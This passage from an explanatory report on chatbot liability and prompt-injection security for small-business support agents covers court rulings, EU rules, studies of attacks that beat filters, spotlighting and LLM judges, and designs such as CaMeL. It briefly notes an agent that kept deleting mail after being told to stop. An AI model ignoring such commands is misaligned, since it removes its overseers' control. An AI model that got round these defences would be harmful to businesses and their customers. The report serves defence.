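The lamp shop customer who hired an electrician could make much the same argument. American lawyers might also use the doctrine of apparent authority, the subject of *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal. Under this doctrine, a business may have to keep a promise its representative had no permission to make, if the business's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the representative could make it. Much then depends on whether the promise was believable. A promise of a free house would not be, but a customer can plausibly believe that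 a shop will pay for a wiring check.

### How far the ruling reaches

*Moffatt* is persuasive but weak as a precedent. Small-claims decisions do not bind higher courts, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* predicts that the rules on AI and corporate liability will probably come from elsewhere. The airline, represented by an employee, also offered a thin defence. A company that produced its contract terms or evidence about its testing might do better.

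The chatbot in this case may not have used a language model. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. PYMNTS describes the case as AI hallucination, but the evidence fits an older chatbot giving an outdated scripted answer just as well. The type of chatbot matters little to the result, since Rivers's reasoning would apply equally to a static web page.

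A ruling by Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May 2026 is stronger authority on language-model chatbots. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose two managing directors are doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The company's website chatbot, when asked, said they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed specialist training.

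Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that its knowledge base contained only correct text from the website. The court accepted that the website had never made the false claim, but this did not help the company. As with Cursor's bot, the model had produced a false statement about something the correct text did not cover.

The judges treated the chatbot as a technical tool that Aesthetify used to talk to customers, so its answers were the company's own commercial conduct. They saw evidence of the company's control in how easily it had corrected the chatbot after a warning letter, by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter that blocked the word for "specialist". They also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes and will check the answers. They reasoned that Aesthetify would hardly have chosen a chatbot to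 talk to customers if it had expected them to distrust its answers.

The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a more lenient test of what it could reasonably have prevented. Patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the company could have checked the answer before launch. This reasoning comes close to requiring companies to test obvious questions before launch, at least in health care, where the court applies stricter standards. The court did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question, so the ruling offers little guidance on deliberate manipulation.

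Aesthetify must pay €260 in costs for the warning letter and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. But the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The law firm DLA Piper suggests in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) that the Canadian and German decisions may be signs that courts are, in effect, holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they took care. This is probably right about the German order, which only forbids future statements and did not depend on fault. It fits *Moffatt* less well, because Rivers did find negligence, though on little evidence beyond the wrong answer itself.

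DLA Piper found no comparable US decision by mid-June 2026. A California statute, AB 316, already bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or argue that someone else shares the fault.

No court in England has settled whether there is a duty of care for chatbot misstatements, though Wong thinks that leading Supreme Court cases point towards one. Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead* that the question is difficult because the traditional law of misrepresentation depends on human intention and agency. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce began consulting on a legal statement about AI harms in January 2026.

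### The platform and the model provider

The lamp shop's customer deals with the shop. She may not know which platform runs the agent or which company made the model, and she usually has no contract with either.

| Party | Position towards the customer | Usual role under EU data-protection law |
|---|---|---|
| The deploying business | Answers for what the agent writes in its name | Controller, which decides why and how to use the data |
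| The support or no-code platform | Usually has no contract with her | Processor, which handles the data for the business |
| The model provider | Usually has no contract with her | A further processor hired by the platform, or the business's own processor if it pays the provider directly |

The Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible for its contractor's work as well as its own. The company may still be able to recover money from the contractor in a separate dispute. DLA Piper likewise warns that businesses may not be able to shift all the blame to a developer or vendor.

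A company that makes an AI system can be directly liable for output it publishes itself. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held a search engine's operator liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews, because the overviews were the operator's own content rather than mere search results. On that reasoning, the lamp shop would be liable for its agent's emails, since they go out in the shop's name.

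The contract between the business and the platform determines who ultimately pays for a failure. If the lamp shop pays $30 a month and the platform's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, the shop could recover at most $360, even if the agent had cost it thousands. The platform may also deny that anything went wrong, as ServiceNow did when it said a risky default was "as designed". Before launch, a business should find out which settings, permissions and checks the terms make it responsible for, and what the platform must report after a failure. Insurance can cover part of the remaining risk. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London has offered cover since May 2025 for legal claims over AI products that perform badly.

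### EU duties that apply without a review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers businesses established in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. Article 32 requires controllers and processors to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, and gives regular testing of those measures as one example. A business that never examined its support agent will struggle to show that its measures were appropriate, even though the regulation does not prescribe a particular security review.

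A personal data breach under the GDPR includes accidental loss, destruction and disclosure, so it doesn't require an attacker. An agent that sends one customer's address to another has caused a breach, and so has one that permanently deletes customers' emails. Under Article 33, the controller must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A processor must inform the controller without undue delay.

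These deadlines are hard to meet if nobody reads what the agent sends. Under Singapore's law, Bee Cheng Hiang notified its regulator two days after the faulty emails went out. Meta could tell Nebraska how many users were affected by the Instagram takeovers because it had records of password resets. The lamp shop's owner would have to search the "Sent" folder to find out how many customers were affected.

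Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has also required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that, unless it is obvious, people are told they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest. The provider of a ready-made support agent is normally the vendor. But a business is also a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An owner who assembles an agent on a no-code platform may therefore be its provider without realising it. If she has it sign its emails "Sam", as Cursor's bot did, and nothing else reveals that Sam is software, she has probably broken the rule with the first reply.

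## Which protections limit the damage?

The lamp shop's owner could use filters, cautious prompts and better-trained models to try to keep hostile emails from manipulating her agent. These defenses have improved a great deal since 2024, but an attacker who keeps sending emails still succeeds some of the time. She could instead rebuild the system so that a manipulated agent can do little harm, which is less convenient but can cap the loss.

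### Five defences in Microsoft's email challenge

Microsoft invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes 461,640 attempts by 839 participants in two phases. For each attempt, a participant wrote one email. The assistant's imaginary user then asked for a summary of recent mail or for information on some topic. The attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the model sent a message with exactly the recipient and content the organisers specified. In the hardest scenario, the content was a profit forecast from another email.

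The participants knew how the defences worked and received feedback on every attempt. The table shows how many of the teams that tried the hardest scenario eventually solved it when the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A trained classifier labels each email as hostile or harmless | 60% |
| Spotlighting | Software marks the email text, and the prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in it | 53% |
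| TaskTracker | A probe compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the email | 44% |
| LLM judge | A second language model reads the email and flags injections | 32% |
| All combined | An attack has to get past every defence | 17% |

Fewer than 1% of the first phase's 370,724 submissions succeeded completely. One reason is that disguising an attack often leaves it too subtle to make the model act. The model called the email tool in response to about 19% of the emails that the defences detected, compared with 4% of those they missed.

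The text classifier did worst. In a later test on attacks that had triggered the tool, two versions of the classifier detected 60% and 68% of the attacks from the first phase, and fewer than half of those from the second. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that real emails usually contain instructions, so a classifier that looks only at the text may not be able to tell them from attacks. For example, a customer might write "please send the replacement to my office."

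The LLM judge detected 99.4% of the first phase's attacks in the same test and raised no false alarms on the organisers' harmless emails. Yet about a third of the teams, which could keep trying, beat it. The 99.4% includes attacks designed to get past other defences, so it overstates how well the judge does against attackers who target it.

### Why stopping 99% of attempts is not enough

Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile emails, and an attacker sends the lamp shop 100 of them. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is:

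1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker will probably succeed, but a better filter still helps because it forces them to send more emails. In Microsoft's challenge, the teams that beat the LLM judge made an average of 506 attempts before their first success, compared with 89 for teams that beat the text classifier. An extra 500 emails would stand out to anyone monitoring an inbox that usually receives 80 a day.

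Real attempts are not independent, so the simple formula exaggerates the risk from a long series of them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, which are still far higher than the rate for a single attempt.

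### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Defences often perform much better in their designers' tests than against someone trying to break them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but the team raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

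Many of the original tests of these protections used a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues mostly used automated attackers that write a hostile message, measure how close it came to working, revise it and try again. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters they tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 human attackers, who collectively succeeded in every scenario. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of those scenarios.

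These rates are for messages that a program had already tuned against the defence, so they don't mean that 90% of a stranger's emails would take over the lamp shop's agent. When the program attacked a filter, it also had the filter's confidence score for each draft, which someone emailing a shop would not have. The researchers gave it plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much that would cost.

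The two studies seem to disagree about whether combining defences helps. In the second phase of Microsoft's challenge, nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini, and Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that stacking defences helped the most. Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks got past several filters at once, say that adding filters does not solve the underlying problem. However, the attackers had different resources. Microsoft's participants had five weeks in that phase and saw only whether each step had worked. The organisers had also strengthened several defences at once, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

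Combined filters probably make an attack much harder but not impossible. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful because they block unsophisticated attacks. A lamp shop probably attracts few sophisticated ones, so a filter is worth having there if it comes with the platform.

### Telling the agent to be suspicious

The owner could also tell her agent to be careful. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how much such instructions matter. Eleven models judged the same 2,000 synthetic emails under ten different system prompts. Half of the emails were ordinary phishing, which is meant to trick people, so the results do not measure resistance to prompt injection.

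GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first, but 97% when the prompt described an efficient assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays. A busy owner could easily write the second kind of prompt without thinking of it as a security decision.

With the suspicious prompt, the models let through an average of only 7% of phishing emails, but they also blocked 57% of legitimate ones. At that rate, the lamp shop's agent would refuse to handle about 46 of the day's 80 emails.

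Litvak got better results by telling the models what to look for, mainly whether the links in an email pointed to the sender's own domain. GPT-4o-mini then caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But an attacker can register one domain and use it for both the address and the links. The share caught fell to 30.1% for such emails. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini also blocked 72% of harmless emails that linked to other sites, such as shared documents.

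Prompt injection differs from phishing, but defenses against it probably have the same weakness, which is that a specific rule in a prompt helps only until an attacker works out how to satisfy it. Litvak thinks fixing this will likely require facts from outside the email, such as the age of a domain. Wu and colleagues' prototype applied the same idea by checking an email's claims with the mail provider.

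### What the newest models resist

Recent models resist prompt injection much better than those in the two defence studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of Gray Swan's attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

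GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 27.0% in OpenAI's comparison and 20.0% in the one that Schneier on Security quotes, so the two companies evidently used different attacks or settings. Their results therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as hard to fool as Astra. Both comparisons do show large improvements over earlier models.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. By the method used earlier for the owner's ten test emails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The result is also for Anthropic's own software, and the same model may do worse elsewhere. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on the earlier Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the chance of a breach within 200 attempts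 was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Part of Astra's improvement comes from training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps looking for new attacks. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not prepare a model for new ones, and that training has to keep searching for them. Collecting more attacks may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

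TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that percentages like these describe attempts in a company's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. The lamp shop might be safer than the tests suggest, because few people will attack it, or less safe, because nobody has tested the model with the shop's tools. Switching to a newer model is still one of the easiest improvements the owner can make, and may only require changing a setting. But even at 0.2% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

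### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose more limited agents, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, nothing in that content should be able to trigger a harmful action.

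The simplest design gives the model a fixed list of actions. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot where her parcel is:

1. The model reads her message and picks one item from the list, such as "send a link to the latest order".
2. Ordinary software checks that the item is on the list and carries it out.
3. The result goes to the customer and never returns to the model.

A hostile customer can make the model pick the wrong item from the list, but cannot add a new one. Text hidden in an order record cannot affect the model, because the model never sees the record. This protection depends on what the list contains. If one item is "issue a $150 credit code", an attacker only has to get the model to choose it. The design also loses much of a language model's flexibility, since it rejects any reasonable request that the developers did not foresee.

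A second design lets the model plan, but only before it reads anything untrusted. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The model plans to read the calendar and then email the boss, and software allows only those two steps. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the planned recipient, but it can still change what the email says, because the model has to read the calendar to write it.

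This works well for an assistant whose user is trustworthy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it gives no protection against instructions in the user's own request, which is a serious limitation for customer support. At the lamp shop, the request is the stranger's email. If the model plans after reading it, the attacker has influenced the plan. To prevent this, the shop would have to fix the steps for each kind of complaint in advance, which would make the system a workflow rather than an agent.

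The third design, which Willison first proposed, separates reading from acting by using two models. A privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads the content but has no tools. Suppose the privileged model needs an email address from a customer's message:

1. It asks the quarantined model to find the address.
2. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label, such as ADDRESS-1, and shows the privileged model only the label.
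3. The privileged model requests an email to ADDRESS-1.
4. The software replaces the label with the real address and sends the email.

Hostile text in the message cannot reach the model that can call tools, but it can still manipulate the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address or writing a misleading reply. If the quarantined model has also processed private data, its answer can contain some of that data in hidden form.

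Limiting what the quarantined model may answer removes much of this risk. For example, an agent that collects invoices can use a separate model call for each file and accept only "invoice" or "not an invoice" as the answer. A hostile file can then cause the model to misclassify it, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files.

Another precaution is to remove the customer's message before the model writes its reply. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's request into a database search, delete the request, and write the answer from the search results alone. Deleting the request would also remove any instruction in it to offer a large discount.

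### How CaMeL tracks data and permissions

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, closes a gap in the planning and two-model designs. Suppose the lamp shop's owner asks an assistant to send the wages file to her accountant, whose address is somewhere in her mailbox. A stranger has sent an email claiming that the accountant has a new address. The assistant follows a correct plan and uses the right tools, but the quarantined model extracts the address from the stranger's email, and the assistant sends the wages file there.

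According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on the system, CaMeL attaches two pieces of information to every value it handles, namely where the value came from and who may read it. Applied to the wages file, the process would go as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the owner's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the accountant's address, open the wages file, send the file to the address.
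2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program has to extract something from an email, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter records that the address came from a stranger's email, and that only the owner and her accountant may read the wages file.
4. Before the file goes out, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its inputs and their records. The stranger is not a permitted reader, so the policy refuses.

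The quarantined model has been completely fooled, and the file stays where it is.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks and attacks for agents with tools such as email and calendars. It stopped nearly all the attacks, and its task performance was comparable to an unprotected agent's, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a "comparatively modest utility cost", meaning that an agent under CaMeL completes somewhat fewer tasks. Some loss is unavoidable, because a program written in advance cannot handle a task whose next step depends on the contents of an email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

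AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks, the same kind of test that made spotlighting look so strong. This matters less for CaMeL, because its policy blocks sending the file to a stranger however persuasive the email is, while a filter has to recognise each new wording. The benchmark is therefore more informative about how much useful work the agent still gets done. The protection depends on someone having written the right policies, since a policy that let anyone read the wages file would not protect it.

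Businesses cannot yet easily buy this protection. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* says no mainstream agent framework has adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. Microsoft has developed a related approach, FIDES, which also blocks attacks by controlling where information can flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. For now, a small firm will mostly have to apply the same ideas in simpler ways.

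### Limits in ordinary software

SC Media also describes the Agents Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change something outside itself. A support agent has to read strangers' messages, so under this rule it should not be able to both access sensitive systems and change things outside itself. Many businesses want an agent that can do both, and they can get closer to the rule by moving the sensitive steps into ordinary software.

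Least privilege should apply to each run as well as to the agent as a whole. The lamp shop's agent may need dozens of different orders over a day, but to handle one customer's email it needs only that customer's orders. If the software gives each run access to only one customer's records, a successful attack exposes only those records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise recommend that a furniture retailer's chatbot be unable to reach another customer's data during a session.

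An authorization check is hardest to bypass when the model cannot select whose record it receives. If an order tool has no field for a customer's email address and the software fills in the logged-in customer's identity, the model cannot use the tool to retrieve someone else's order. A business can handle refunds the same way by having the software take the amount from the order.

Spending caps, by contrast, allow some fraud but limit the amount. They need to cover total spending as well as single payments, whereas the lamp shop's $150 limit applied only to each code.

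Controls on outbound channels are the last chance to stop stolen data from leaving. Software can restrict a message to a preset recipient, strip out images and unfamiliar links, or allow only prewritten text. Each of these measures blocks only some of the routes. Even an ordinary reply to the permitted recipient can leak data, so restricting the recipient works best when the agent has seen only data that the recipient is allowed to have.

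All these limits work no matter how the attacker words the message. They can still have bugs, such as Instagram's missing address check, so it is safer if one can fail without disabling the others.

### Asking a person to approve

Many vendors recommend that a person approve important actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe requests, and that even careful reviewers can miss data hidden in invisible characters. If the lamp shop's owner had to approve all 80 replies a day, she would soon be approving them without reading them carefully.

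It also matters whether software enforces the approval. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately confusing office tasks, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user first. The policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). With such a policy, the model decides when to ask, so it can fail to ask. A payment tool that does nothing until the owner clicks a button avoids this problem. Approval is most useful for a few unusual or expensive actions, when the request takes its facts from the business's own records rather than from the email, which could misrepresent them.

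### The lamp shop, redesigned

The lamp shop's redesigned system still uses a model to read support email, but the model no longer has tools. It chooses one of six labels: delivery question, return question, product question, damaged item, missing item, or anything else. Software rejects any other output and follows fixed steps for each label.

| Part | First version | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The shop's main mailbox | A separate mailbox for support |
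| What the model reads | The new email and anything a search finds | The new email |
| What the model can do | Call four tools | Choose one of six labels |
| Order details | All go to the model | Software uses them, and the model never sees them |
| Replies | Free text to whoever wrote | Prepared text; order news and credit codes go only to the address on the order |
| Store credit | Up to $150 per code, any number of codes | One code per order, up to the price paid or $150, and at most $500 in any 24 hours |

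Moving support to its own address is probably the most useful of these changes for the effort involved. The letters to the accountant and the password-reset messages stay in the main mailbox, which the platform can no longer open once the owner revokes its old permission.

An attacker might send the false fault report that worked well in Wu and colleagues' tests, and the model might believe it, but the model can still only output a label. If it chooses "damaged item", the software looks for an order from the sender's address. An attacker without an order gets nothing. If he forges a real customer's address, any credit code goes to that customer. If he has bought a lamp, he can falsely claim that it arrived broken and get one credit for its price, but he could have done the same when a person answered the email.

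Prepared replies do not fully protect a customer whose former partner can still open her old mailbox. He can learn from the reply that a parcel is on its way, but it does not contain her new address.

The $500 cap is there in case one of the other checks fails. Suppose a bug lets one hostile request a minute obtain a full-value code. An attacker would need about 100 emails a minute to achieve that rate against a filter that stops 99% of them. Under the first design, an hour would cost the shop:

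60 codes × $150 = $9,000

With the cap, once three full codes have brought the total to $450, the software will issue at most another $50 until 24 hours after the first code. The loss in that time cannot exceed $500, whatever the attacker's success rate.

A daily cap of $500 can still let an attacker take more than that. If the cap resets at midnight, an attacker can take $500 just before and $500 just after, and if the owner is away for two weeks, the loss can reach $7,000. The software should therefore alert her when the total reaches the cap and issue no more codes until she has checked. That limits the whole attack to $500, provided that the cap is set in the store's own software, where neither the model nor an email can change it. If the store has no such setting, the owner may have to pay a developer to add it.

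The cap can also inconvenience honest customers. A badly packed shipment could produce seven complaints about $89 lamps in one morning. The first five credits would come to $445, and the last two customers would have to wait for the owner.

She also has to deal with every email that does not fit a label, such as those from customers who write from a different address than the one they ordered with, want to change a delivery, or describe two problems at once. The agent no longer writes personal apologies or looks through old emails for earlier complaints. If prepared replies cover 50 of the day's 80 emails, and each email takes five minutes to answer by hand, the redesign saves a little over four hours a day, compared with nearly seven for the first version. The other 30 emails take the owner two and a half hours. They include the one from the customer who asks whether the shop will pay an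 electrician, which the owner now decides instead of the agent.

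## What does a security review involve, and is it worth the delay?

The lamp shop's redesign is still a plan, and the owner has to check that the running system matches it. A small firm can do this in five steps, which might take a shop of this size 12 hours, including some of a developer's time.

| Step | What the owner has to establish | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| List access | Who can write to the agent, what it can read and what it can do | 2 |
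| Mark what she cannot undo | Which mistakes she could still reverse the next day | 1 |
| Check identity and permissions | Whether ordinary software refuses the wrong person and the wrong amount | 3 |
| Send hostile messages | What happens when someone fools the model, or when it has no answer | 4 |
| Confirm logs, off switch and owner | Whether someone would notice a failure and could stop it | 2 |

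### Who can write to it, and what it can reach

Anyone can write to the support address, so the owner checks whether the actual settings match the access the redesign allows. She finds in the mailbox provider's list of connected apps that the platform can still open her main mailbox, because creating the new connection did not cancel the old one. She revokes the old permission.

She also asks what else reads the support mailbox, a question that would have exposed the Supabase flaw. She turns off the AI assistant in her phone's mail app because it summarises both mailboxes, so a model that reads strangers' emails can also read her letters to the accountant.

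### What she cannot undo

The owner can cancel a credit code until someone spends it, but she cannot recall an email. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends explicit human approval before an agent sends external email, deletes data or makes financial changes. Approving every reply is impractical at 80 emails a day.

She can get much of the same protection in other ways. If the store's software makes new codes valid only from the next morning, she has time to cancel a suspicious one. Prepared text limits what a mistaken email can reveal or promise.

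### Checking permissions without the model

An attacker might get the model to output any of the six labels, so the owner has to know what an attacker could do with each one. The developer runs 24 tests without the model, triggering each label by hand for four kinds of sender: a customer with a recent order, a customer who has already received a credit for her order, a stranger with no order, and someone whose message fails the mail provider's forgery check.

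The developer then requests codes in a test copy of the store until the software stops issuing them at $500, as planned. But the alert goes to the support address, where the agent files it under "anything else", so the owner has it sent to her phone instead.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that inspection can make an agent secure. He told ReversingLabs that an agent generates new behaviour each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. This is a good objection to approving the shop's first agent, which could combine four tools in any order, but a weaker objection to the redesign, because the developer can test all six labels. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, points out in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not.

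### Hostile messages and honest questions

The owner now includes the model in her tests. She writes 30 hostile emails based on known design flaws, including false reports of a mailbox fault, quoted "approvals" from staff, and requests about someone else's order. She sends them to a test mailbox connected to the test store, which contains an invented customer whose details should never appear in a reply to anyone else. She sends each email three times because models can respond differently to the same text.

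If the model chooses the wrong label in nine of the 90 runs, the system still passes as long as no credit code or order news reaches someone who is not entitled to it. Even if none of the 30 different messages causes a failure, the method used for her original ten emails shows that messages of that kind could still succeed almost 10% of the time. The 24 permission tests are therefore stronger evidence, since they don't depend on how persuasive her emails were.

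She adds ten honest questions that the shop has no policy on, including whether it will pay an electrician. All ten should get the label "anything else" and go to the owner. The incident data behind OWASP's 2026 list suggest that this test is worth the time. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the risks, but it ranked near the top in the incident record.

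### Logs, an off switch and an owner

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises logging prompts, tool calls, approvals and the data sources an agent used. To check her logs, the owner picks one test email and tries to work out from the log alone which label it got, which order the software opened, what it sent and to whom. If she can't do this, she won't be able to tell a regulator how many customers a failure affected.

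The off switch can't rely on messaging the agent, since Summer Yue's agent kept deleting mail after she told it to stop. The owner practises using her phone to disconnect the platform at the mailbox provider and disable credit codes in the store. She also checks that new emails then wait for a person to handle them.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for the agent each day. The owner does this and names a colleague to cover her holidays, and the colleague practises the same two steps. Together they write a half-page plan for responding to a failure, which covers stopping the agent, replacing its passwords and access keys, finding out what it reached, and telling the people affected.

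### The launch decision

The first version should not launch. The first two hours of the review would have revealed the lethal trifecta and the unlimited credit codes.

The redesign can launch because the owner has fixed what the review found: the old mailbox permission, the phone assistant and the misdirected alert. For the first two weeks, she sets the cap at $250 and reads the log every evening. She also writes down the remaining risks, such as false claims about broken lamps.

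### When to repeat it

An agent can become unsafe even if no one at the firm changes it. The package postmark-mcp, which gave agents a tool through the Model Context Protocol, had fifteen clean versions before its maker added a line of code that stole data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). A review of any of those fifteen versions would have found nothing wrong.

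The owner should repeat the relevant steps after a change:

- After a change of model, she sends the 40 saved emails again, which takes an hour or two.
- A new tool or data source calls for a new access list and new permission tests.
- If a vendor adds a feature that reads customers' messages, she treats it as a new agent.

She should also recheck the connected apps and the log every few months, because some changes come without notice. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

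### How this compares with official guidance

OWASP's list covers all applications built on language models, so parts of it matter little to a lamp shop. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the new ranking and the changes since 2025.

| 2026 rank (2025 rank) | Risk | What the shop's review does about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt injection | Hostile emails, and permission tests that assume the model is fooled |
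| 2 (2) | Sensitive information disclosure | Access list; the invented customer |
| 3 (6) | Excessive agency | Six labels, capped credit, codes she can cancel |
| 4 (3) | Supply chain | A new review when connected software changes |
| 5 (4) | Data and model poisoning | Nothing; the shop depends on the model's maker |
| 6 (10) | Unbounded consumption | Nothing yet; she needs a spending limit at the model provider |
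| 7 (9) | Misinformation | Ten honest questions without an answer |
| 8 (7) | Hidden context exposure | Little; she should check that the system prompt contains no secrets |
| 9 (8) | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not needed, since the redesign has no knowledge base |
| 10 (5) | Improper output handling | Software rejects anything except the six labels |

The comparison shows two gaps in the five steps. They would have missed "unbounded consumption", which means that someone can run up the shop's bill, perhaps by sending thousands of long emails. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends caps on tool calls, retries and spending. The steps would also have missed a secret in the system prompt. OWASP tells designers to assume that outsiders can discover any hidden instructions, so the prompt should not contain a supplier's password.

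In other respects, the shop's review matches the official advice. OWASP's leaders open the list with "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", and tell designers to make sure nothing important breaks when someone fools it. The Isle of Man's guidance recommends narrow tasks, minimal permissions, logs and an incident plan. The guidance also recommends staff training, which the shop's review lacks, but its list of controls does not include sending the agent hostile messages before launch.

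OWASP now has a separate list for agents, and its leaders say that a model belongs there if it has tools and memory and its actions have consequences. A review of the shop's first agent would have needed both lists. The redesign is close to what the LLM list covers, which is a model used as one component of ordinary software.

### Are criminals attacking these agents?

Most published attacks on email and support agents are researchers' demonstrations. The Instagram takeovers are confirmed criminal abuse, but they exploited a missing address check. The owner could reasonably ask why she should prepare for an attack that criminals seem to rarely use.

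OWASP's data appear to support her. OWASP (2026) says its 2026 ranking drew on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data made up a quarter of each risk's score, and a practitioner vote made up the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, according to the OWASP report as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine.

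These incidents are not all attacks. The records come from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. A vulnerability database lists flaws, including many that a researcher reported before anyone exploited them. The number of successful attacks behind a low count depends on three things:

recorded attacks = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that anyone records

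A low count of recorded attacks could mean few attacks, effective defences or poor detection. For example, ten recorded attacks could come from 20 attempts if half succeed and victims report every success. They could also come from 1,000 attempts if defences stop 99% and victims report the rest, or if 20% succeed and only one success in 20 is recorded.

OWASP favours the explanation that defences are working. It reports that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true of large companies with security staff, but it is harder to believe of small firms or the many open-source agent projects that have no injection tests. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, any benefit from defence must come mostly from limits on what agents can do, and the shop's first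 agent had almost no such limits.

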